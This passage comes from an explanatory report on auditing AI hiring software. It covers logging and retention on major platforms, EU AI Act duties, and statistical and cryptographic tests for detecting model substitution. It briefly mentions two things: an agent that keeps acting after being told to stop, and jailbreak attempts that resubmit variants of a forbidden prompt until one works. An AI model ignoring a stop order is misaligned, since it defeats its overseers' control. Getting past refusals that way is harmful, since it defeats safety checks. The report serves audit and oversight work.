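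The researchers found 2,937 logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a random sample of 340. Of these, 249 (73.2%) recorded no metric and mostly helped developers find bugs. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance and 15 recorded the model's weights. The purpose of the other 11 was unclear. None clearly recorded a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability.

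Some of the developers measured fairness without logging it. One credit-risk project saved its fairness results in a separate file, which an auditor who asked only for logs would miss. But only 14 projects used any fairness functions.

Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects, and 22 replied. Twenty-one agreed that logging fairness metrics was vital for auditing. None reported recording individual fairness, which means whether similar people get similar results. The survey is weak evidence of what developers generally think, because only 0.8% of the contributors replied and the questions began "Do you agree".

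The study proposes a logging framework with five categories: performance, fairness, explainability, privacy and security. An application vendor that followed it might log the difference between men's and women's selection rates every month, and an auditor could see when the gap began to grow. Most of these figures describe a model's overall behaviour, so they wouldn't explain the nurse's score. The main exception is how much each feature contributed to each prediction, which the study recommends logging.

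### What the platforms record

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted language models, can record most of the nine items. But this logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. An application vendor that turned it on in June would have no Bedrock log for March.

Each record contains the time, the caller, the model's identifier, the full request, the full response and the number of tokens, the word fragments by which vendors usually charge. The request should include the system prompt and any settings the application specified. Retrieved documents appear only if the application put them in the request. The log may include the model's tool calls, but it doesn't show what happened inside the tool or what the recruiter did.

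Bedrock's log can have gaps even when logging is on. It misses calls through some of the service's other endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to), and it covers one region at a time. Images and texts over 100 KB go into separate files, so an auditor who received only the main log might have none of the scanned résumés.

On Microsoft's Azure, customers also have to turn on request logs. Microsoft describes a gateway that records token counts and the model's name, and can optionally record the text of requests and responses. A sample Azure record in Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* gives the length and time of a request and its response, but not the text of either. An auditor could use that record to help show that a call took place, but not to explain why the nurse scored 58.

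Model developers keep some records of their own. The logs OpenAI keeps to detect abuse can include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep prompts or outputs by default, except for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

| Record | Default | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock's request log | Off | People the customer authorises | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration |
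| Azure's request log | Off | People the customer authorises | Depends on the customer's settings |
| OpenAI's stored responses | On for its Responses interface | The customer | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log | On | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| Anthropic's retained content | On for its most capable models only | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated system flags the content | 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged |

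The customer in this table is the application vendor, so the employer and its auditor can read these logs only if the vendor shares them.

Other information never appears in the customer's log. Both developers screen requests for misuse with programs called classifiers and keep some of the results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows the company to keep the scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. A customer's log would also normally omit any instructions the platform added after receiving the request.

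### Retention against privacy

A complete log of the hiring software contains thousands of people's names, addresses and work histories. The longer a company keeps it, the more people a thief or a careless employee could expose. But an applicant may complain months after a rejection, and by then the log could be the only evidence.

Some customers therefore arrange zero data retention, under which the platform doesn't store their prompts or the model's responses, with a few exceptions. OpenAI requires customers who choose European storage to adopt this or another special retention arrangement, so the platform may not have a copy of a European application vendor's data. The vendor being audited can still keep its own log, but the auditor then has no other copy to compare it with.

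Safety monitoring is another reason to keep data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept content for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, even if they have zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as submitting hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt until one works.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that argument but proposes a different solution. Automated systems would look for patterns in content that the customer stores itself or encrypts with its own keys, and OpenAI's staff would see only a problem's type and severity. This would protect privacy better if it works as described. Neither approach would help a nurse who complains in November about a rejection in March.

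The application vendor could keep different parts of its log for different periods. The model version, prompt version, score and recruiter's action reveal less about an applicant than a résumé does, so the vendor could keep them for as long as applicants can bring a claim. It could delete the résumé text sooner and keep a hash, a short code calculated from the text. If the nurse later supplied the identical text, the auditor could recalculate the hash and confirm the match. Changing even a comma would produce a different hash.

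### What the EU AI Act requires

From December 2027, when the AI Act's rules for hiring systems start to apply, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after release, and help deployers monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

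The Act mostly leaves open what logs must contain. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the people who verified each match. A hiring vendor could therefore record times and scores but not the system prompt, and argue that this was enough.

The application vendor, as provider, must keep the logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the employer the same duty, though data protection law can change the period. Each company's duty covers only the logs it controls. Neither duty normally binds the platform vendor, even for records that only the platform vendor holds. Six months would also be too short for the nurse's complaint, so the employer needs a contract clause on retention.

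Article 26 gives the employer several other duties, and it needs the application vendor's help with most of them.

| The employer's duty | What it can do alone | What it needs from the application vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Save its own interview and rejection records | Regular exports of scores, prompts and model versions |
| Monitor the system | Compare interview rates from month to month | Instructions for reading the logs, and notice of changes |
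| Report risks and serious incidents | Stop using the software and alert the authorities | Records that show what failed and whom it affected |
| Provide human oversight | Appoint and train recruiters with the authority to overrule a score | An explanation of the software's limits |
| Tell applicants about the AI | Put a notice on the application form | Confirmation of which features use AI |

Two technical standards are meant to supply more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither was final. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, written to support the AI Act, was out for comment. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on choosing which events to log, protecting the logs, and recording events that may indicate a substantial modification.

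According to VDE's summary of an earlier draft, the international standard covers failed operations, retries and fallbacks. This would help an auditor discover that the hiring software had switched to a backup model during an outage. But the draft doesn't require a fixed format, so two vendors could both follow it and still produce logs that are hard to combine.

### Finding missing records

An auditor can look for gaps in the application vendor's log by comparing it with the platform's bill. Suppose the usage report behind the bill records 10,000 calls to the model in May, and the log contains 9,400. The auditor checks all 9,400 and finds that the model received the whole résumé every time. The other 600 remain unexamined, so up to 600 applicants, or 6%, could have had their résumés cut short.

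If the log had lost the 600 calls at random, the clean result would still be reassuring. Even if only two of the 10,000 calls had failed, the chance that both were among the missing 600 would be about 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.4%. But logs often lose particular kinds of calls, such as those that time out or use another endpoint, and these may be the calls most likely to fail.

Token counts can show whether the missing calls were unusual. If the bill covers 30 million input tokens and the logged calls used 24 million, the 600 missing calls used 6 million. They averaged 10,000 tokens each, compared with about 2,550 for the logged calls. The missing calls were probably for applicants with very long résumés, which the software might cut short.

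Some differences between the vendor's log and the platform's bill have innocent explanations. The platform might count retries separately, or the bill might include another product the application vendor runs from the same account. Bedrock lets the caller attach labels to each request, which could separate one employer's calls from another's. Matching totals don't prove that the log is complete, since calls through a second account would appear in neither the log nor the bill, so the auditor should also compare both with the number of scores the employer received.

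An auditor can test the vendor's log directly by submitting marked requests and later searching for them. For example, the auditor might submit 50 invented résumés through the ordinary product, each with an unusual detail such as a prize for growing leeks. If the log drops 6% of calls at random, the chance that all 50 appear is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the test would probably reveal that records are missing. The marks should be in the résumé's text, because the vendor could use a label such as "audit" to identify which records to preserve. The auditor can also check that each record has the right time, the whole résumé and the expected model version, and search again just before the promised retention period ends.

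### Detecting altered records

A log can be complete in May and different by November. The application vendor controls its own log and might delete an embarrassing record or correct an old score. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

*h*ₙ = hash(*record*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

In a log where each record's hash also covers the previous hash, changing one record changes its hash and every later one. But a vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate them all. Somebody else therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash, perhaps by having the software email it to the auditor every night. The auditor could then detect changes to any record except those made since the last email.

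This method protects records only after the system writes them. It can't recover a call that nobody logged or correct a false entry. Auditors therefore still need bills and marked requests, as well as a separate check that the model named in the log produced the answer.

To supervise its staff, Anthropic logs each time a reviewer opens a customer's retained conversations. Reviewers can't alter or suppress these entries.

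### When the system is an agent

So far, the hiring software has made one call to one model for each score. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself, often using other companies' services. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns that ordinary logs aren't enough for agents, which call tools and delegate work to other agents.

If the application vendor replaces its software with an agent that checks licences, reads scanned diplomas and arranges interviews, the records of one application might be in four places.

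| Step | Who holds the record | What may be missing by the time of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides to check the nurse's licence | The platform vendor | The transcript, if the application vendor has deleted it |
| A search tool queries the nursing register | The tool's operator | The query and answer, if the operator keeps them only briefly |
| A program converts the scanned diploma to text | The platform vendor, in a temporary workspace | The converted file, if the workspace has expired |
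| A calendar service sends an invitation | The calendar company | The message, if the company doesn't log its contents |
| A recruiter approves the interview | The employer | The reason, if the recruiter never wrote it down |

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the transcripts of agents that run on their services until the customer deletes them. This is more useful to an auditor than a 30-day limit, but it lets the organization being audited choose which transcripts to keep. Neither company's retention rules cover data that an agent sends to outside tools.

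Small gaps in the logs add up over a long task. If each step independently has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, an auditor could fully reconstruct a 5-step task 77% of the time and a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

The application vendor can reduce these losses by giving every task an identifier that all the services record. It can also copy each tool's output into its own log as soon as the output arrives, since the nursing register may have changed by the time anyone asks what it showed in March. Anthropic is also testing a feature that exports records of an agent's steps to a monitoring service of the customer's choice.

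The auditor also has to put the steps in order. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after somebody has told it to stop. Suppose a recruiter cancels a task at 10:00:00 by the employer's clock, and the calendar company records an invitation at 10:00:03 by its own. If the two clocks could differ by five seconds, the auditor can't tell whether the agent ignored the cancellation or had already sent the invitation.

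## Checking which model the platform is running

A log entry can list the right model even if the platform answered the request with another model, or ran the right one with a fault or different settings. An auditor who tested the hiring software in May therefore has to check that the platform still runs the same model, and runs it in much the same way, before relying on the results in November.

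### How the model in use can change

Some changes leave a clear record and others leave none.

| Change | Example | Would the application vendor's log show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | The platform vendor releases a new version, and the application vendor adopts it | Yes, if it records the exact version |
| Retired version | The platform withdraws the version from the May tests, and the application vendor has to switch | Yes, if it records the exact version |
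| Changed settings | The platform changes its default temperature | Only if the application sets the temperature itself |
| Compression | The platform stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory | Probably not |
| Routing | A gateway sends short résumés to a cheap model and long ones to an expensive model | Only if the gateway reports its choice |
| Fault | A software bug garbles some of the answers | No |
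| Substitution | The platform answers one request in ten with a cheaper model and charges for the advertised one | No |

Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 saves about three quarters of the memory, but the rounding errors can change which word the model outputs. Whether this counts as model substitution, where the platform serves a different model from the one advertised, depends on what the platform promised. Before testing, the auditor and the auditee should agree on how much compression is acceptable.

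Some platforms deliberately deceive their customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines deceptive claims by "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to well-known models. An application vendor that buys access through a little-known reseller should worry about this more than one that deals directly with the developer. A model's behaviour can also change because of an honest mistake.

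### Faults that customers noticed first

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic at first could not tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August and found three faults. Its September report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes them.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
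| 5 August | A routing fault began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults began. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |
| 29 August | A routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers made the routing fault more common |
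| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2–12 September | Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other changes |

Customers got partial explanations before the full account, which came about six weeks after the routing fault began. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a notice that Claude Opus 4.1 had given lower-quality answers from 25 to 28 August because of an update to the software that runs the model. On 9 September, he quoted another about a separate bug in two other models.

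All three faults were in the infrastructure around the models, so a customer's log would probably still have shown the correct version. The effects depended on where the customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's cloud it affected fewer than 0.0004%. An auditor who tested Claude through one of these services could have missed a problem that occurred daily on another.

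A small test could also have missed the fault on Anthropic's own service. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, the chance that 200 independent requests would all avoid them is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. The actual requests were not independent, because once a user reached a wrong server, their follow-up requests tended to go there too. As a result, some customers got many bad answers while others got none.

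Anthropic's own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use. It also said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders can't verify.

A similar episode in 2026 affected Anthropic's coding products but not its programming interface. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made the products' answers worse in March and April: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the coding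 tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Anthropic had told users about the lower reasoning default when introducing it. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The application vendor in the hiring example could make the same mistake by telling the model to keep its reasons under 50 words, and an auditor who tested only the platform's model would see no change.

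Vendors' status pages can help an auditor interpret odd results. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, reported a possible problem with three parts of the company's programming interface. OpenAI had been investigating for eight minutes and had not yet given a cause. An auditor who had tested hiring software that morning should repeat the tests if the software uses that interface.

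### Comparing the platform's answers with a known copy

If the model is open, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, a customer can have it checked without waiting for the vendor's explanation. The auditor can run a copy, send the same prompts to the copy and the platform, and compare the answers. The answers will usually differ somewhat even if the models are identical, because language models choose words partly at random, so the auditor needs a statistical test.

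Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the answers position by position. For each prompt, the auditor collects about ten answers from each source and counts how many positions contain the same character in two answers. The test then calculates

difference = *A* + *B* − 2*C*,

where *A* is the average number of matches between two answers from the copy, *B* is the average between two answers from the platform, and *C* is the average between one answer from each. If both run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the difference should be near zero. Suppose instead that *A* is 12, *B* is 14 and *C* is 9. The difference is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8.

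To decide whether 8 is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the difference each time. If only one shuffle in a hundred gives a difference of 8 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. The full method also scales the counts, but the comparison works the same way.

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test could often detect a small amount of extra training, even when the training was on computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

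They then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than $1. Some differed from Meta's published model as much as a different model would. Only two of the companies disclosed methods that could change the answers.

A flag doesn't prove that a company substituted a model. Perplexity failed every test, but its sample answers were unusually similar to one another, which a lower temperature could also cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers say they did not share the work with any of the companies before publishing it.

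*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to be harder for a dishonest platform to recognise. A platform that receives ten copies of the same prompt could suspect an audit and send them to the genuine model. This test sends each prompt to the platform only once, and the prompts can be ordinary user requests. The auditor runs each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the genuine model.

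The copy then scores every answer by how far down its list of likely next words each word appears. If the platform's answer scores higher than 62 of the copy's 100 answers, its rank is 0.62. If the models are the same, the ranks over 100 prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten above 0.9. If 30 are above 0.9, the platform's answers contain too many words that the copy rates as unlikely.

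In most of the experiments, the rank test detected changes better than model equality testing did. It was also less sensitive to trivial differences. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position, and model equality testing flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. Neither test could reliably detect compression to 8 bits. For two of the three models, the rank test flagged the 8-bit version about 5% of the time, which is the rate of false alarms it allows.

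### How API-TAIL works

Both tests check whether the platform's answers match one particular way of running the model. But honest platforms choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default system prompts, often without documenting these choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that tolerates them. It relies on the fact that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write.

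The auditor sends, say, 200 different prompts to the platform and runs the answers through a local copy of the advertised model. The copy calculates the probability of each word (strictly, each token) in the answers. A word's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

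Some surprise is normal, particularly where many words would fit. The test therefore subtracts the average surprise that the copy would expect from its own choices at that point. Adding up these differences over the whole answer gives *S*. Adding up the variances, which measure how much the surprise normally varies at each point, gives *V*. The standardised score is

*z* = *S* / √*V*.

Suppose an answer's total surprise is 45, the expected total under the copy is 30, and *V* is 16. Then *S* is 15 and *z* is 15/√16 = 3.75, which means the answer's surprise is 3.75 standard deviations above the expected total. An answer with a total surprise of 32 would have a *z* of 0.5.

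If the platform uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed, all its answers will look too surprising. The test therefore recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures, from 0.30 to 1.80, and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. This removes most of a shift that affects every answer, but it doesn't hide a few substituted answers, because they barely change the chosen temperature. In one setting, replacing 10% of the answers raised it only from 0.498 to 0.567 on average.

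The auditor counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, only about 0.27 of 200 honest answers would exceed 3 on average. Real scores don't, so the auditor can't flag a platform just for having one or two.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, repetition penalties, system prompts and degrees of compression. For each configuration, the auditor simulates 2,000 honest audits and finds the number of outliers that 95% of them don't exceed. The threshold is the highest of these numbers. If three configurations gave 3, 5 and 7, the threshold would be 7, and the auditor would flag a platform with 8 or more outliers.

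The choice of configurations affects how often the test raises false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left out the penalties for repetition, the test wrongly flagged the developer's own service in 27% of simulated audits, compared with 3.5% when they included the penalties.

### What API-TAIL can and cannot detect

The researchers tested services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They requested answers of up to 30 tokens with fixed settings, and answers of up to 400 tokens with each platform's default settings. The table shows how often the test detected a platform that used a closely related model for 10% of its answers. The substitute for Qwen was the previous release, and the substitute for Gemma was a model from the same family that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

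| Setting | Flag if outliers exceed | Highest false-alarm rate | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 7 | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long answers | 5 | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short answers | 8 | 0.3% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long answers | 5 | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each of the 26 honest endpoints, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and required two to eight minutes of computing on one graphics processor.

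The researchers classified the endpoints as honest based on what the companies advertised and a short test of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody inspected the servers, so an endpoint that secretly replaced a few answers might have been classified as honest. The researchers also created the substitution cases themselves by mixing real answers from the substitute with answers from their own copy.

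Ten less standard endpoints were analysed separately, and the test flagged some of them often. One service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Several services running heavily compressed versions of Gemma also failed many of the long-answer audits. An auditor who gets a flag should therefore ask the platform about its prompts and compression before accusing it of wrongdoing.

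The test rarely detected one substitute, Qwen's previous release, when it came from the developer's own platform. In long-answer audits with 200 requests, the detection rate was zero, compared with 69% when the same release came from an outside provider. On the developer's platform, the rate never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The platform's default settings may have made the answers too predictable to stand out, but the study doesn't establish the cause. This matters because the previous release is an obvious choice for a platform that wants to save money without customers noticing.

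The two earlier tests did worse in Mei and colleagues' comparison. When the tests' thresholds were set using the same range of legitimate configurations, both tests had zero power to detect 10% substitution in the short-answer settings with 200 requests. In a separate check on Qwen, model equality testing was used in a way closer to what its inventors intended, but it also had zero power, even with 25% of the answers replaced.

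The earlier tests compare the answers as a whole, so a threshold loose enough to allow every legitimate temperature also allows a little substitution. They are still useful if the platform documents its settings, because the auditor can then set a much tighter threshold. Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed API-TAIL, and they adapted the rival tests themselves, but they fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the platforms' answers.

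Even a valid test may leave an auditor unsure. If the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a platform replaces a tenth of its answers, a clean result in the setting with short Qwen answers would lower that only to about 7%. A flag would raise it to about 51%, assuming the highest false-alarm rate. The auditor would do better to send more requests or ask for longer answers than to report a single clean result as proof.

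### What to do when the model is closed

API-TAIL needs the model's parameters to calculate the probability of each word, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude or GPT, whose developer keeps the parameters private. The rank test has the same limitation. Asking the model for its name instead doesn't reliably reveal its size, version or compression, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

An auditor can still check whether a closed model has changed. In model equality testing, the reference answers can come from the platform itself at an earlier date. For example, the auditor could save a set of answers during an audit in May and compare new answers with them in June. This would detect many changes, but if the platform was already serving the wrong model in May and kept serving it, the June answers would match and the auditor would not discover the error.

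Some platforms also return the log probabilities of the most likely words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal a change to the model as small as one step of further training. A small change usually alters the probabilities before it alters the answer. But many platforms don't provide them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses few tokens and doesn't require access to the model's parameters, which makes frequent checks more practical.

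If both the developer and a cloud company offer the model, the auditor can compare its answers on the two services. This might have exposed the routing fault in August 2025, which was much more common on Anthropic's own service than on the cloud platforms. But two services running the correct model can give different answers because their settings differ, and the comparison could miss a fault they share.

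The monthly résumé tests may be the most useful check on the hiring software. In May and every month afterwards, the auditor submits the same 200 invented résumés several times each. If a résumé's average score normally varies by about 1 point between batches, and in September most of the averages have moved by 4 points, something has changed. The auditor can't tell from the test whether the cause is the model, the prompt or the résumé reader, but the test measures what matters to applicants. The auditor can rerun the name test straight away and look for the cause later.

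### Proof from secure hardware

A platform can help the auditor confirm which model it is running by revealing the random seed, the number that determines the model's "random" choices. With the seed and a copy of the advertised model, the auditor can check whether each word is the one that model should have chosen, not only whether the answers look typical. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check of this kind. The check has to tolerate a few mismatches caused by small numerical differences between computers.

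Secure hardware can provide evidence of which model is running without giving the auditor a copy of it. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the computer's owner can't normally inspect or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor calculates a hash of the software loaded there and signs a statement containing the hash. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved software can then confirm that this software was running.

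Secure hardware can add little processing time. In their later work on auditing, Scaramuzza and colleagues cite experiments in which it took between 1.05 and 2.13 times as long as ordinary processing. But these experiments used older image-recognition models, and the figures may not apply to a large language model running across many chips. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the processor could let someone read the protected data or forge the result.

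Attestation covers only the machines that provide it. A platform could attest one server and send some requests to another that it hasn't attested. To rule this out, the platform would have to attach a signature to each answer linking it to an attested machine, and the application vendor would have to check the signatures. The attestation should also cover any system prompts and filters that the platform adds.

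### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The platform vendor could use one to prove, without revealing the model's parameters, that the approved model gave a nurse a score of 58.

The vendor first publishes a hash of the model, which commits it to that exact version. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. In the equation

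*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*,

*C* is the circuit, *x* is the public input, *w* is the secret data, including the parameters, and *y* is the output. The vendor produces a short proof that it knows a *w* that matches the published hash and satisfies the equation. The auditor can check the proof quickly without learning *w* or repeating the calculation.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the model. In the October 2025 version of their study, Scaramuzza and colleagues measured several proof systems on four small neural networks. The table shows average times for the two systems they tested on all four networks.

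| Network | ezkl: produce a proof | ezkl: check it | SNARK: produce a proof | SNARK: check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.49 s | 0.01 s | 0.75 s | 0.56 s |
| Small image network | 1.4 s | 0.01 s | 0.80 s | 0.56 s |
| Digit-reading network | 18.3 s | 0.04 s | 4.2 s | 0.57 s |
| LeNet5, an early image network | 65.7 s | 0.10 s | 18.8 s | 0.61 s |

Speed and proof size depend heavily on the system. A third system, STARK, took about 43 minutes on the small image network, while GKR, a specialised system, took a third of a second on LeNet5. Proof sizes ranged from less than a kilobyte to 767 kilobytes for LeNet5.

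The newer version of the study used a different computer and different models. A model with 110 parameters ran in less than five millionths of a second, but producing the proof took about half a second, roughly 100,000 times as long. Proofs for an image model with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds. Even the image model is tiny compared with a language model that has billions of parameters.

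Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Priveri, a system that splits the calculation among several independent companies and plants test inputs to catch cheating. Priveri took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter language model, so a 100-token comment on an applicant would take about 37 minutes.

A platform could also prove which model it used for only a random sample of its answers. If 10% of all its answers came from a substitute model, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and a sample of 100 almost always would. The platform must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. Otherwise, it could use the right model for the sample and a cheaper one for everything else.

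### What the proofs leave unproved

A zero-knowledge proof covers the model the vendor committed to, which may not be the one customers use. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. A dishonest vendor could produce valid proofs for the approved model while using a different model to score real applicants. To close the gap, the vendor would need to attest the live service, or commit to every input and output as it occurs so the auditor can connect them to the proofs.

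The proof also covers a slightly rounded version of the model, because circuits can't handle ordinary decimal arithmetic efficiently. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the relative error at up to 0.001. For a score of 75, that is up to 0.075 points, which could matter to an applicant who scores 74.95 when the cut-off is 75.

A decision can be unfair even if the model's calculation is correct. If the application cut a long résumé short, the platform could give a valid proof that the approved model had scored the part it received. The auditor would still have to compare the input in the proof with the résumé the applicant sent, and run the name and qualification tests.

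### Stating what the findings cover and when they lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For the hiring software, a finding might begin, "Between 4 and 15 May 2026, in version 4.2 of the screening software, for warehouse and nursing jobs." It should then identify the exact model version, the service and region that ran it, the system prompt, temperature and other settings. If the platform wouldn't disclose something, such as any compression of the model, the auditor should write "unknown" instead of leaving it out.

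The auditor should also say how they established the model's identity, because a reader who sees only the model's name can't tell how strong the evidence is. A version name in the vendor's log is much weaker evidence than a test of 400 answers that found no sign of substitution, and such a test is weaker evidence than a signed attestation for every answer.

Different changes affect different findings, so one expiry rule for the whole audit would be too crude.

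| Change after the audit | What happens to the findings |
|---|---|
| New model version, or the old one retired | The name and qualification findings lapse until the auditor repeats the tests |
| New system prompt, temperature or amount of reasoning | The same, even if the model stays the same |
| New compression, region or cloud company | The auditor repeats a sample of the tests, and all of them if the scores have moved |
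| A statistical test flags the model | The auditor suspends the findings about the model and looks for the cause |
| The platform reports a fault | The findings don't cover the affected dates, and the employer rechecks those scores |
| New cut-off score | The name finding still holds for the scores, but any forecast of interview rates lapses |
| New kind of job | The findings never covered it, so the auditor runs new tests |

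Findings about the past, such as last year's interview rates, don't lapse. What lapses is the expectation that this year's rates will be similar.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a system as often as it changes. Governance changes slowly and needs only periodic review, each new release should prompt its own review, and automated tests can monitor the programming interface continuously. For the hiring software, this could mean a full audit every year, the name tests after each announced change, and a monthly run of the 200 fixed résumés.

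The findings also need an expiry date, because a platform may never announce a change and a monthly test can miss it. The date should be earlier if the application vendor requests the model by a general name rather than an exact version, because the platform can redirect a general name to a newer version.

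## What the audit report can conclude, and who acts on it

An employer deciding whether to keep using the hiring software needs an overall conclusion as well as a list of dated findings. Financial auditors choose from four forms of conclusion, and the same four work for machine learning. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a failure or lacked evidence, and on how much of the system the problem affects.

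| Form | When an auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | There is enough evidence, and the system meets the criteria | The name and qualification tests pass, and reliable records show which model ran throughout the period |
| Qualified | The system meets the criteria except for a limited failure or gap | The tests pass for nursing jobs, but the software ignores forklift licences in warehouse applications |
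| Adverse | The failures are so serious or widespread that the system as a whole doesn't meet the criteria | Changing the name changes the score in every kind of job |
| None possible (a disclaimer) | So much evidence is missing that any opinion would be a guess | The application vendor refuses a test account and won't export any scores |

A disclaimer leaves open whether the software is fair, so a vendor that expects an adverse opinion might withhold evidence to get a disclaimer instead. The employer can weaken this incentive with a contract clause that attaches the same consequences to a disclaimer as to an adverse opinion when the vendor's refusal to cooperate caused the disclaimer. It would be unfair to apply the clause to an application vendor that shared everything while the platform vendor refused, so the report has to state who withheld what.

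### How to word a scope limitation

In a useful scope limitation, the auditor states what they asked for, whom they asked and what reply they got, then explains which criterion the missing information affects, what they did instead and what could still be wrong. "Certain information about the model was unavailable" is too vague, because readers can't tell whether the platform vendor refused to provide the information, nobody kept it, or the auditor asked too late.

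If the auditor had no way to tell whether the model changed, the report should also say "we could not determine whether the model changed", which is more honest than "we found no evidence that the model changed". The report should state this limitation next to the conclusion it affects, since many readers will never reach an appendix.

A finding for the hiring software might read like this:

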